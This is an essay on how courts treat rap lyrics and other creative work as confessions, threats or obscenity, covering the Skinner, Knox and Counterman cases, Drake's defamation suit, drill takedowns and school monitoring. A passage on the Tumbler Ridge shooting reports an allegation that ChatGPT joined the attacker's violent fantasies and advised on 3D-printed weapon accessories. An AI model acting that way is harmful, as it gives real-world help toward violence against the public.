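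The State's side had two serious arguments. A dissenting judge in the lower appeal court thought the lyrics helped explain why Skinner would shoot a man on his own sales team, but Peterson's account of the missing money explained that too. New Jersey's Attorney General argued that gangsta rap was a multi-million-dollar industry, so jurors would be too familiar with it to be shocked. That may be true of many jurors, but if violent lyrics are so common that they no longer shock anyone, they are also very weak evidence about the person who wrote them.

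The court had been more lenient in 2001, in the case of Koskovich, who had lured two pizza deliverymen to an abandoned house and shot them dead. It let the jury hear a few garbled lines about killing people, found in a notebook in his bedroom, because the crime had no obvious motive and the lines suggested that he killed for the thrill. The lines contain few details of the murders and probably would not pass the test the court set in *Skinner*.

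### What a violent verse does to the odds

If 1,000 defendants all write in a violent genre and the other evidence makes each of them 10% likely to be guilty, then 100 are guilty and 900 are innocent. If 90% of the guilty and 80% of the innocent write violent lyrics, the police will find such lyrics in the notebooks of 90 guilty people and 720 innocent ones. A defendant whose notebook contains violent lyrics is therefore guilty in 90 cases out of 810, or 11.1%, which is about one percentage point higher than without the notebook.

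All the figures in this example are invented. What matters is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of guilty people who would produce the evidence divided by the share of innocent people who would. Here that is 90% divided by 80%, or 1.125. Multiplying the odds of guilt by this ratio gives the updated odds, so 1 to 9 becomes 1.125 to 9, which is again a probability of 11.1%.

| What the police find | Share of guilty writers | Share of innocent writers | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt, starting from 10% |
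|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent lyrics | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 11.1% |
| Violent lyrics, if a juror wrongly thinks that few innocent writers produce them | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| A detail known only to the culprit | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 95.7% |
| The same detail after rumours have spread | 20% | 5% | 4 | 30.8% |

A juror who doesn't know the genre may assume that only violent people write like this. That mistake raises the probability to 25% in the second row, even though the lyrics and the crime are the same. A defence expert who explains what rappers usually write about corrects the juror's estimate of the innocent share.

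An unpublished detail in a lyric is strong evidence of guilt because innocent writers would almost never include it, even though most guilty writers would leave it out too. If police search the notebooks and don't find such a detail, the probability of guilt falls only from 10% to about 8%. A detail becomes much weaker evidence once the neighbourhood hears about it. Before relying on one, investigators need to know who else could have learned it from a witness, a news report or a post online.

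Police who search enough verses in a suspect's notebooks will eventually find one that looks like the crime. If each of 100 unrelated verses has a 1% chance of resembling a particular shooting by accident, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A prosecutor who reads out only that verse makes a likely coincidence look remarkable, so the jury needs to know how many verses the police searched.

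### Which details connect a verse to a crime

Dennis Greene of Kentucky killed his wife by cutting her throat. A few days later, he filmed himself rapping that she had made him mad and he had taken her life, and he gave his own name in the song. He didn't deny the killing but said he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. The Kentucky Supreme Court held that the jury could see the video because it showed how he felt about the killing soon afterwards and suggested he had planned it. The New Jersey Supreme Court and Campbell and Blaisus treat Greene's video as an example of lyrics that a jury should hear.

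A song can also be useful evidence when nobody thinks its story is true. In a New York robbery case, the prosecution showed a rap video in which the defendant drove the Mercedes that the robbers later used. The video proved he had access to the car, regardless of the lyrics.

Courts in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington have adopted New Jersey's test. Maryland's highest court added that a closer match between lyrics and crime also makes the lyrics less unfair to admit, because jurors can use them as evidence about the crime instead of the defendant's character. Massachusetts requires the lyrics to be connected to the crime in time as well as in detail, and its highest court said in 2023 that the judge must tell jurors what they may use the lyrics for. But no court has said exactly how specific a match must be. One Maryland judge dissented because she thought the lyrics in that case were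 too generic to prove much.

To make the decision more consistent, Campbell and Blaisus offer trial judges fourteen questions. Eight are about probative value:

- which legal framework applies
- what the prosecution wants the lyrics to prove
- who created them
- when they were created
- in what context, for instance as a commercial record or a private note
- what they mean to the writer or the recipient
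- how closely they resemble the crime
- whether other evidence already proves the same thing

The other six are about prejudice. The judge asks how the prosecution plans to use the lyrics, how they portray the defendant, whether they contain bigoted or offensive language, and what researchers have found about their effect on jurors. The judge then considers whether cutting parts of the lyrics or instructing the jury would reduce the harm.

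The couplet about the man left on the kerb "with his engine still warm" shows how the questions work. Suppose someone is shot beside his car on a stormy night, and police find the couplet on a suspect's phone. If the suspect saved it a year earlier, it can't describe the killing. If he saved it the morning after the killing, the kerb and the storm still prove little, because both could have been on the local news. The warm engine would matter if the police had withheld that detail.

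But the suspect may not have written the couplet. If he asked a chatbot for a verse about a shooting and the chatbot added the engine, the match is a coincidence. If he mentioned the engine in his request, then the request is the evidence, and it would be just as strong if the chatbot had refused. Investigators would therefore need the whole conversation as well as the verse.

The questions are sensible, but they are unweighted, and Campbell and Blaisus don't want judges to treat them as a checklist. Two careful judges could answer all fourteen the same way and still reach opposite rulings. Campbell and Blaisus defend this discretion on the grounds that every case is different, but they concede that judges have applied the existing rules unevenly, some thoroughly and others with hardly any analysis. The list should help a judge who hadn't thought of these questions, but it won't do much to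 restrain one who has already decided that rap lyrics are autobiographical.

### The same words under another label

Jurors might take lyrics more seriously as evidence just because they are told the lyrics are rap. Psychologists have tested this by giving the same lyrics different labels. In the 1990s, Carrie Fried showed part of a song to people in malls, coffee houses and other public places in a south-western American city. The song was "Bad Man's Blunder", released in 1960 by a folk group, the Kingston Trio, in which a man feels mean, shoots a deputy and goes home to bed. Fried told some readers it was rap and others it was country. Those who thought it was rap judged it more harshly on every question.

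Stetson University's *Rap as Evidence* (2022) calls the difference in Fried's results drastic. Later experiments found a smaller one. *The Threatening Nature of "Rap" Music* (Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich, 2016) reports three online studies in which people rated their agreement with fourteen statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some statements were about whether the song was offensive or needed regulating, and others were about whether it was literally true.

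| Study | Lyrics | People analysed | Overall negative reaction | Did people take the lyrics more literally as rap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Bad Man's Blunder" | 126 | Higher for rap than country, by 0.37 standard deviations | Yes |
| 2 | Johnny Cash's "A Boy Named Sue" | 231 | 4.69 for rap, 4.20 for country | Yes |
| 3 | "Bad Man's Blunder", with the songwriter's race stated | 314 | 4.72 for rap, 4.10 for country, 4.06 with no label | No significant difference |

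The third study suggests that the rap label lowers people's opinion of a song, rather than the country label raising it. Whether the songwriter was described as black or white made no significant difference. Dunbar and colleagues suggested that mentioning race may have made people careful not to seem biased. In the first study, the label affected only the older half of the participants, but the second study did not confirm this.

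The results on literal truth matter most for whether people read lyrics as confessions, and they are weaker than the others. In the first study, people in both groups mostly doubted that the song came from the writer's own life, with agreement averaging 3.15 for rap and 2.48 for country, where 5 was neutral. In the third study, the label made no significant difference to how literally people took the song. There is better evidence that the word "rap" makes people dislike a lyric than that it makes them read the lyric as a confession.

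None of the participants were jurors. They read a few lines without hearing any other evidence or any instructions from a judge, and most were white. Campbell and Blaisus also point out that the effects were fairly small. The average rating for whether the lyrics were threatening was 3.18 for country and 4.21 for rap, so even the rap group tended to disagree that they were. Still, a small effect in the same direction could matter in a close case, especially because rap lyrics used as evidence in court are usually much more graphic than a folk song about a deputy.

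Stuart Fischoff's 1999 experiment used harsher lyrics, which were violent and sexually explicit and came from a 1995 murder trial. He described a hypothetical 18-year-old black man to participants and showed some of them the lyrics as the man's own work. Those who read the lyrics thought worse of him on every trait and were more likely to think him capable of murder. The lyrics alone hurt participants' opinion of him more than a murder charge alone did. But Fischoff compared lyrics with no lyrics, so his results can't separate the effect of the genre from the effect of the content.

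In a recent experiment by Putter, Miller and Belfi, the hypothetical man was only a fan of the song, not its writer. Participants who also learned that he was accused of murder reported giving more weight to the lyrics than to the accusation, according to PsyPost's *People judge rap music fans as more capable of murder*. The accusation could have been false, but they had no reason to doubt his taste in music, so the result doesn't mean they thought liking the song was worse than killing someone. In a second study, with 504 people, Putter and colleagues gave the lyrics various labels, and 86% of participants took them for rap anyway. A judge who stops prosecutors from using the word "rap" may therefore not help a defendant much.

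In Dunbar's doctoral research, people who already believed that a defendant was guilty were more likely to read his lyrics as a confession, according to the UCI School of Social Ecology's *Graduating PhD student studies danger using rap music criminal trials*. A juror who does this counts the same evidence twice. A witness persuades her that the defendant did it, so she reads his lyrics as an admission and then trusts the witness more because of them.

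### What prosecutors can say, and the reply

Some people do rap about crimes they have committed. One California defendant admitted that at least half of the lyrics in his case related to the crimes charged. In another case, a man's lyrics described shooting informers, wrapping them in blankets and dumping them in the street, which is how the government said he had killed a witness. If a jury never hears such lyrics, it may acquit a murderer. No one would think it unfair to read the jury a letter that said the same thing, and prosecutors can reasonably ask why lyrics should be treated differently.

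A strict rule for admitting lyrics as evidence could have absurd results. A New York bill would have made prosecutors prove that a lyric was literal "rather than figurative or fictional". Greene, who killed his wife with a kitchen knife, rapped that he had cut her neck with a sword. Campbell and Blaisus worry that, under such a rule, a judge would have had to exclude his account of the killing because of that one exaggeration.

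This is a good argument against excluding all lyrics from evidence, but not for admitting violent lyrics in general. The lyrics in these examples matched the killings in specific ways, and courts applying *Skinner* would probably admit most of them. London's Metropolitan Police similarly argue that some musicians disclose real information about violent crimes and that prosecutors should be able to use it. Overton (2026), in *Violent Music is Not Evidence of Violent Crime*, accepts that a detail known only to the murderer might carry weight, but objects to prosecutors using a song to show what sort of person the defendant is. He supports changing the law to create a presumption against using creative work as evidence.

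Overton cites a BBC count of 252 defendants in England and Wales who had drill or rap lyrics used as evidence against them between 2020 and 2023. Drill is a style of rap full of threats to rivals. The police's argument depends on the lyrics containing real information about a crime, and the count doesn't show how many did.

He also suspects that lyrics matter most when there is little other evidence, as is often the case when the attackers wore masks and witnesses are afraid to talk. Under the rules of evidence, a judge may give lyrics more weight when the prosecution has little else, because they add more to the case. But the jury is then also more likely to convict on the lyrics alone.

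A Kansas murder case shows the danger of treating lyrics as confessions. Deon Austin was 17 when someone shot two teenagers at an apartment complex in 2022, killing one of them. Prosecutors told the jury that he had confessed in raps he later made up on phone calls from jail. His lawyer told the Kansas Supreme Court on 18 May 2026 that jurors had said they based their verdict on the lyrics, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Are rap lyrics criminal evidence in Kansas or just artistic expression?* (2026). Austin is serving a life sentence, with no chance of parole for at least 53 years.

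The State admitted that a line about blood on someone's "kicks" might not be its strongest link to a victim who had lost a shoe. It relied more on a line about an empty clip, since a ballistics report suggested that the gunman had probably fired a full clip. But many rappers who have never shot anyone could write a line about an empty clip. Unless the lyrics contained something more specific, they were closer to the first row of the table of odds than to the third.

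### What legislatures have changed

In 2022, California passed the first American law on the use of creative work as evidence. The judge must assume that a lyric has minimal value as a true account unless the defendant created it near the time of the crime, it is similar enough to the crime, or it contains details that were not public. The judge must also consider whether the lyric could bring racial bias into the trial, and must decide whether to admit it without the jury present.

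The law has a large gap. In *People v. Hands*, the defendant streamed himself singing along to songs about finding and killing a rival while he pointed a gun at the camera. About half an hour later he shot four people, in what he said was self-defence. A California appeal court ruled in 2025 that the limit on literal truth didn't apply, because prosecutors had used the video to show intent. The result seems right, given the timing and the gun. But prosecutors offer many lyrics as evidence of intent, including Skinner's. California's legislators had specifically warned that this purpose was not enough to justify a substantial risk of unfair prejudice.

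Louisiana's statute changes less. It forbids prosecutors to use creative work to prove bad character, which the state's courts already disallowed, and requires them to give notice before using it for anything else. New York's stricter bill would have presumed lyrics inadmissible and required prosecutors to overcome that presumption with clear and convincing evidence. It passed the state senate but not the assembly. A 2024 Maryland bill was similarly strict, and a New Jersey proposal would have banned the use of a defendant's creative work as evidence.

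Federal courts still accept the reasoning that kept Foster's notebook in evidence. In August 2026, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld the drug and gun convictions of the Arkansas rapper Bankroll Freddie. According to Law360's *Rapper's Lyrics Rhymed With The Crimes, 8th Circ. Says*, the court allowed his lyrics as evidence because they showed he knew drug and gun terminology. Many of his listeners also know those terms, so this knowledge is weak evidence unless he had claimed not to understand them.

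The rule against character evidence gives defendants much less protection at sentencing. A Texas jury sentenced James Broadnax to death for murdering two music producers in a robbery in 2008. To impose that sentence, Texas jurors must find that the defendant will probably be violent again, so prosecutors may argue that he is a violent man, and they used Broadnax's rap lyrics to do so. On 27 April 2026, the US Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal over the lyrics, without deciding whether using them was lawful. Three days later, it refused a last appeal based on his cousin's confession to the shootings, and Texas executed him that evening, as Runnels (2026) reported.

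A man's lyrics help predict whether he will hurt someone only if people who write such lyrics go on to do so more or less often than similar people who don't. Dunbar and colleagues knew of no study that had established even whether rappers commit more violence than other musicians.

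## Songs, posts and stories read as threats

Prosecutors who treat a lyric as a confession use it as evidence that the singer committed another crime, such as a shooting. If they charge him with making a threat, the lyric itself is the alleged crime. He can be guilty even if he never meant to hurt anyone, because the law on threats protects people from fear as well as violence. The court therefore has to decide how listeners would take the words and what the singer knew about that when he used them.

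In US law, a true threat is a serious expression of intent to commit violence, and the First Amendment doesn't protect it. Calvert (2023) observed in *Counterman v. Colorado* that such exceptions to free speech protection typically evolve over decades. The true threats exception took more than fifty years to reach its present form, and several of the main cases were about jokes or songs.

### From a draft protester to a Facebook rapper

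During the Vietnam War, a young man named Watts told a discussion group in Washington that he would not report for his army medical exam. If they ever made him carry a rifle, he said, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L.B.J." A court convicted him of threatening President Lyndon Johnson, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1969. Saylor (2018), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamal Knox*, gives the Court's reasons. Watts was taking part in a political debate, where people exaggerate. The threat was conditional on his joining the army, which he had just vowed not to do. His listeners also laughed. Only the condition appears in the sentence about Johnson, so anyone who read that sentence alone would have missed most of the evidence that it was harmless.

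Lower courts then mostly considered how a reasonable person would take the words, and paid less attention to what the speaker intended. The Supreme Court complicated this in a 2003 case about burning crosses. It held that Virginia could ban burning a cross to intimidate someone, but seven of the nine justices objected that the state's law let jurors infer that intent from the burning alone. People also burn crosses to express solidarity with a group, or in a play.

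After his wife left him in 2010, Anthony Elonis posted violent and threatening lyrics on Facebook under the name Tone Dougie, with disclaimers that they were fictitious. His wife obtained a court order against him, and he asked in another post whether the order was thick enough to stop a bullet. He also adapted a comedy sketch about how it is illegal to say you want to kill the president, making his wife the target and adding a diagram of her house.

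The trial judge told the jury to convict Elonis if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts as threats. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough, because it would make him a criminal for carelessness. The Court was interpreting a federal statute, so it did not settle what the Constitution requires. A lower court later upheld his conviction because the evidence that he knew how the posts would sound was overwhelming. His wife had gone to court for protection from him, so a label saying "fiction" was unlikely to reassure her.

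### What turned Jamal Knox's song into a threat

In 2012, Jamal Knox sped away from a traffic stop in Pittsburgh, crashed and ran. Police caught him with heroin and cash, and found a loaded, stolen gun in the car. While he and his friend Rashee Beasley were facing charges, they recorded a rap song whose title echoed N.W.A's 1988 protest song against the police. Someone else uploaded it to YouTube, and a link appeared on a Facebook page that probably belonged to Beasley. A judge found Knox guilty of making terroristic threats and intimidating witnesses, charges based only on the song.

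Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2018. It relied on these facts:

- Knox named two officers, Kosko and Zeltner, and said the first verse was for them.
- Both were due to testify against him.
- He complained that the police kept "knockin' my riches", slang for seizing cash, which Kosko had done when he arrested him.
- He claimed to know when a shift ended, and threatened violence where the officer slept.
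- He said he knew who the informants were and would kill one with a Glock.
- He said his mother had told him not to record this, but that he would make the city believe him.
- Most of the threats were unconditional.
- The officers knew that their colleagues had found a loaded gun near his feet.
- The trial judge found that he meant the song to reach them.
- Both officers were frightened. Kosko gave the song as one reason for leaving the force, and Zeltner received time off and a security detail.

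Some features of the song suggested that Knox was performing: he rapped as "Mayhem Mal", boasted of an apparently imaginary "ghetto superstar committee" and used sophisticated production effects. The court accepted that rappers may adopt personas and that, in many cases, nobody could reasonably take violent lyrics as a sincere statement of intent. But it refused to treat a stage name and a genre as decisive, because then anyone could threaten anyone else, however severely, as long as the threat was in a gangsta rap song.

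Some facts on the list are more convincing than others. Rappers often insist that they mean what they say, so the line about Knox's mother proves little. The explanation of the slang is also less convincing because it came from an officer who worked in the same police zone as the two victims. But Knox had a grievance against two real witnesses, and he told them that he knew when they went home. Without the names and the coming trial, his song would resemble many others in which a rapper rages at the police.

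The court's reasoning is weaker than its result. It read the cross-burning case as ruling out the reasonable-listener test, so it considered the context mainly as evidence of what Knox intended. A judge who doesn't ask how an informed listener would understand a lyric can easily find a sinister intent in an ordinary one. Knox's lawyers objected to the court's approach when they asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, and several well-known rappers filed a brief explaining how their audiences understand such songs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019.

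### How much the speaker has to know

The Supreme Court made the listener part of the test again in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician who did not know him. She never replied and repeatedly blocked him, but he kept making new accounts. He told her to die, and also wrote, "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado's courts judged the messages by how a reasonable person would see them. Counterman was sentenced to 54 months in prison, according to U.S. Courts, but the Supreme Court set the conviction aside.

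Under its ruling, a prosecutor must prove that the statement conveys a threat to its recipient, whatever the speaker intended, and that the speaker was at least reckless. The ruling, as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Counterman v. Colorado*, requires that he "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view his words as threatening violence. The table applies the possible standards to a man who posts a violent verse naming his former wife.

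| Mental state | What he was thinking | Enough for a conviction? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He wanted her to feel threatened | Yes |
| Knowledge | He was practically certain that she would | Yes |
| Recklessness | He knew there was a serious risk that she would, and posted it anyway | Yes |
| Negligence | It never occurred to him, though it would have occurred to a reasonable person | No |

Justice Kagan, who wrote the majority opinion, wanted to protect speech that people misread. People may keep quiet about things they are entitled to say because they fear that a listener or a court will misunderstand them, or that they will have to pay a lawyer even if they win. They have less to fear if the state must prove that they saw the risk that their words would be taken as a threat. But some people who terrify others will then go free because nobody can prove what they were thinking. Requiring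 proof of purpose would let even more of them go, so the Court settled on recklessness as a compromise.

Justices objected to the compromise for opposite reasons. Justice Barrett thought the objective test already protected innocent speakers, since the reasonable listener is supposed to know the full context. Justice Sotomayor thought recklessness was too low a bar for threats in general, and worried about a teenager who sends another pupil violent lyrics before he has learned what is acceptable. Barrett's test would be a good safeguard if real jurors judged lyrics as the reasonable listener would, but the experiments on rap labels suggest that some jurors would dislike the teenager's lyrics more just because they were rap.

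Critics also point out that Counterman's crime was stalking. Few of his messages were threatening on their own, and at the hearing Chief Justice Roberts joked that he might have made the remark about "cyber life" himself. Whalen was afraid because the messages kept coming. A fortieth gloomy love poem from a man the recipient has blocked might well be a threat too, even though a single such poem would not be, and a test designed for single statements can miss this.

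### What listeners take as fact

Genre also matters when someone sues over an insult, because a statement can be defamatory only if listeners would take it as a claim of fact. In 2024, the rappers Drake and Kendrick Lamar traded hostile songs. In the most successful, "Not Like Us", Lamar called Drake a "certified pedophile". Drake sued Universal Music Group, which had released and promoted the song, and did not sue Lamar.

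Judge Jeannette Vargas dismissed the case on 9 October 2025. According to SDNY Blog, the deciding factor was the overall context of Lamar's accusation. Bloomberg's *Drake’s ‘Not Like Us’ Universal Music Defamation Suit Tossed* (2025) quotes her as saying the song is full of "profanity, trash-talking, threats of violence" and exaggeration, which she counted as signs of opinion. She concluded that a listener who hears a rapper abuse his rival this way doesn't expect accurate reporting.

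So violent language helped to protect Lamar's song but helped to convict Knox. The rulings are compatible, even though both men named their targets. Drake had been trading insulting songs with Lamar, so he and the audience knew the song was part of a rap battle. Kosko and Zeltner, by contrast, were witnesses in a prosecution and had reason to fear Knox when they heard his song.

An appeal court in New York heard Drake's case on 4 December 2026, and its ruling is probably weeks or months away. ABC News' *Drake's lawyer argues Kendrick Lamar's 'Not Like Us' crossed a line* (2026) describes the hearing. Drake's lawyer said the song went beyond an ordinary insult because Lamar makes the same accusation eight to ten times. Universal's lawyer replied that Lamar is not Walter Cronkite, the trusted newsreader, and that the false insult would have to come from someone whose community exalts him as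 a truth-teller. Judge Myrna Perez asked whether anyone in any rap battle would meet that standard, and Universal's lawyer couldn't name one.

That exchange exposed a weakness in Universal's argument, which comes close to implying that nothing in a rap battle can be defamatory. *Drake's "Not Like Us" Lawsuit Appeal Set for Oral Arguments in December* (Setaro, 2026) reports that outside groups with an interest in the outcome have nevertheless taken the company's side, including a free-speech institute at Yale and a group of social scientists and legal scholars. Universal needs only the narrower defence that listeners usually discount insults in rap battles and that this song gave them no particular reason to do otherwise.

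Drake's lawsuit also objected to the single's cover, which showed an aerial view of his Toronto house dotted with markers like those on maps of sex offenders. He argued that the song encouraged vigilantes. The song's genre doesn't answer this complaint, because listeners who treat every lyric as exaggeration can still learn from the cover where he lives.

### A drill track and the Metropolitan Police

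Outside court, the people who decide whether a song is a threat may never hear from the singer. In January 2022, an Instagram account that promoted British music posted a clip of "Secrets Not Safe" by the London drill rapper Chinx (OS). The Metropolitan Police asked Meta, Instagram's owner, to review everything that contained the track, saying it could lead to retaliation between gangs. Meta decided the lyrics referred to a 2017 shooting and were a veiled threat. Its staff removed 52 posts containing the track, and its software removed the track another 112 times. Meta restored the clip after the account holder appealed, then removed it again eight days later when the police complained a second time.

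Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, overruled the company in November 2022. It found too little evidence of a credible threat, and criticised Meta for relying on the police without properly testing their claims. According to figures the Board obtained, the force asked social media and streaming companies to review or remove music 286 times between June 2021 and May 2022. Every request concerned drill, and 255 led to a removal.

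The police did have a serious argument, because a coded threat is meant for a rival who understands it, and the average listener's view may be worthless. Detectives who know about a feud may understand a line that baffles a moderator in another country. But they can usually explain what the line refers to, who would feel threatened and what has happened recently between the two groups. Citing a shooting from five years earlier doesn't explain these things. Platforms should require such an explanation before they remove a song, especially from a police force whose requests all concern one genre.

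### Stories that software reads at school

School monitoring software often examines writing that the author has shown to nobody. The student in Marana, Arizona, suspended over a joke threat in an unsent email, had a better case than Watts in one respect, because the supposed target never received it. His threat was also conditional, and his mother knew he was joking, but the software captured the sentence without any of these facts.

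Few published figures show how often such programs mistake stories for threats. Even the count of alerts that officials dismissed in Lawrence, Kansas, doesn't give the false-alarm rate for fiction. To calculate that, the district would need to know how many violent but harmless stories its pupils wrote, including the ones the software ignored.

Pupils' writing can also frighten people without being a threat. In California, a 15-year-old boy gave two classmates a poem headed "Dark Poetry", whose speaker said he "can be the next kid" to bring guns to school. One of them fled the campus. A juvenile court found that he had made a criminal threat, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the finding in 2004. It reasoned that the poem said he could bring guns, not that he would, and that he had asked one of the girls about a poetry club when he gave her the poem.

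But schools can punish writing that isn't criminal. In 2002, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court considered a pupil's website that listed reasons his teacher should die and asked visitors for $20 towards a hitman. The judges thought it was a crude joke rather than a true threat, but they let his expulsion stand because he had disrupted the school. So if a pupil's story triggers an alert, his school could still punish him even if the story isn't a true threat.

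### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

AI companies also read things that users may have shown nobody else. Threat law fits these conversations poorly because they may not have frightened anyone. It isn't clear whether something said to a chatbot can count as a threat, and the case of the Florida woman arrested over what she told Claude may test this. When a company considers calling the police, the most important question is whether the user is going to hurt someone.

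OpenAI acknowledges that people talk about violence in fictional, historical and political contexts and that software may not fully capture intent, so its staff read flagged conversations. Reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time before deciding whether the risk to others is imminent and credible. They can still misjudge a person who turns out to be dangerous.

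In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, according to Canadian police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that software had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered referring it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", so they only banned the account. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account.

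O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the same account under its newer, more flexible criteria. That may be true, but any company can write criteria that catch a case it already knows about. It is harder to establish how many harmless people the same criteria would catch. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no baseline for that figure. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. The report would be most useful if it gave both the number of referrals that led the police to a real danger and the number that led them to someone writing fiction.

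Outsiders can't yet judge whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable, because the chats are not public. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Other lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

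*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises a November media report alleging that ChatGPT engaged in graphic violent fantasies with the attacker and also gave advice on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories. If the allegations are right, the combination should have worried people more than the fantasies did, because many novelists need a gruesome scene but very few need a working weapon.

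### What a chatbot can know about the user's mind

In Watts, Elonis and Knox, much of the decisive evidence came from outside the words: the laughter, the court order and the coming trial. A chatbot rarely has such evidence. It can't tell whether the user owns a gun or whether the recipient will laugh. It has what the user has written and, in some products, a record of earlier signs of risk. OpenAI tested short safety summaries that give ChatGPT this kind of context, and they scored well for factual accuracy, averaging 4.34 out of 5. But if a novelist has spent six chats on a character who is planning a murder, the summary should also mention the novel.

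A chatbot has one advantage over a judge because it can speak to the user before he sends anything. Under *Counterman*, guilt depends on whether he saw the risk that someone would feel threatened. If the chatbot points out the risk, a user who hadn't thought of it can change the verse. A user who sends it anyway will find it hard to claim later that he didn't see the risk.

The verse about the neighbour, variant (b), can be innocent. Suppose the two men insult each other in rhyme at the pub every Friday. The neighbour is then in Drake's position and expects abuse. But suppose instead that the neighbour has just complained to the council about the user's noise, and the user wants the verse to mention when the neighbour gets home from work. That verse would share several of the features that led to Knox's conviction. If the user gives no context, the chatbot can't tell which situation it is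 dealing with, so it should invent a name and leave out the street. If the user explains about the pub, it can reasonably use the neighbour's first name. It should still omit the street, because only strangers would learn anything from it.

In variant (d), where the user will send the verse to "someone", the opening lines describe a killing that has already happened. These lines threaten nobody on an album, but if the user sends them to a man who owes him money, they suggest that he has killed before. The chatbot can't check what the user says about the recipient, but it can see what changes he asks for. A producer has no use for a line that gives the exact sum owed or a deadline of Friday. If the user asks for such details, the chatbot should refuse, even if he has said the verse is for a demo.

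Refusing is enough if the user has only asked for a verse. But if he then asks how to find out when the debtor leaves work, he is no longer asking for help with a song, and a trained reviewer should read the whole conversation.

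## Obscenity law and the test of artistic value

Several countries allow a sexual work that would otherwise be criminal if it has enough artistic value. Courts in obscenity cases may therefore have to judge how good a work is as art, which they can leave aside when deciding whether a song is a threat. Judges have argued for more than a century about how much artistic value is enough and who should assess it.

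In US law, only sexual material can be obscene. The Supreme Court refused in 2011 to extend the category to violent video games, so no amount of violence could make the verse about the man left on the kerb obscene.

### How value became a defence

In *R. v. Hicklin* (1868), an English court considered *The Confessional Unmasked*, a pamphlet about the sexual questions that Catholic priests supposedly asked women in confession. Henry Scott, who sold it, wanted to discredit the Catholic Church, not to arouse anyone. The judges held that his motive was no defence. They asked whether the material tended to "deprave and corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences" and who might get hold of it. A book could therefore be judged obscene because of its likely effect on its most impressionable readers, whatever its merits.

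American courts adopted the Hicklin test, and many let prosecutors prove their case with selected passages. In 1929, a Boston jury convicted the publisher Donald Friede for selling Theodore Dreiser's novel *An American Tragedy*. The jurors heard the passages the prosecutor objected to, but the judge would not admit the whole novel as evidence. Other judges were already moving away from this method. In 1933, John Woolsey, a federal judge in New York, read all of James Joyce's *Ulysses* before ruling that it was not obscene.

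In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court rejected the Hicklin test, which judged a work by the effect of isolated passages on the most susceptible readers. The new test considered how the dominant theme of the work as a whole appealed to the average person. The Court still upheld Samuel Roth's conviction for posting obscene material. It discussed value only to explain why the First Amendment did not protect obscenity. Ideas with "even the slightest redeeming social importance" had full protection, and the Court considered obscenity to have no such importance.

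Nine years later, lawyers defending an eighteenth-century novel relied on that explanation. Massachusetts had banned John Cleland's *Memoirs of a Woman of Pleasure*, known as *Fanny Hill*, and the state's highest court had said that a book need not be "unqualifiedly worthless" to be obscene. The Supreme Court reversed the ban in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966). Three justices wrote that the state had to prove a book was "utterly without redeeming social value", and could not weigh any value it had against its sexual content. Courts could presume under *Roth* that an obscene book was worthless, but *Memoirs* required prosecutors to prove it, which was difficult because almost no book is utterly worthless.

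### The three parts of the Miller test

Marvin Miller posted five brochures for illustrated sex books to a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, which had not asked for them. The manager opened the envelope with his mother, and they complained to the police. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), a majority of five justices used his case to write the test that still applies. A work is obscene only if all three of these things are true:

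- The average person, going by the community's present standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, meaning a shameful or morbid one.
- The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a "patently offensive" way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
- The work as a whole "lacks serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value".

A prosecutor must prove every part of the test, so serious value is a complete defence. A novel with serious literary value is lawful, however lewd or offensive it is. The majority gave medical textbooks as an example of explicit material worth protecting.

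The word "serious" made prosecutors' work easier because they no longer had to show that a book was worthless, which the majority called a burden "virtually impossible to discharge". The majority also wanted to stop publishers from protecting obscene books with token additions. It repeated a remark from an earlier case that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf would not save an otherwise obscene book. Someone who types "this is a literary novel" above a request to a chatbot is trying much the same thing.

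### Why local opinion does not decide value

Jurors may use local standards to decide whether a work is offensive, since people in different places take offence at different things. *Miller* left unclear whether they could also use those standards to judge its value. In 1983, detectives in Rockford, Illinois, bought magazines from attendants at two adult bookshops. The trial judges told the jurors to consider how ordinary adults across Illinois would view the magazines, and both juries convicted.

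In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it was unconstitutional to instruct jurors to judge a work's value by community standards. A work's value does not change from one community to another. The First Amendment protects valuable works even if most people dislike their ideas, and that protection would be weak if the same people could declare the works valueless. Jurors should instead ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work as a whole. A work can pass this test even if only a minority of the population would find such value in it.

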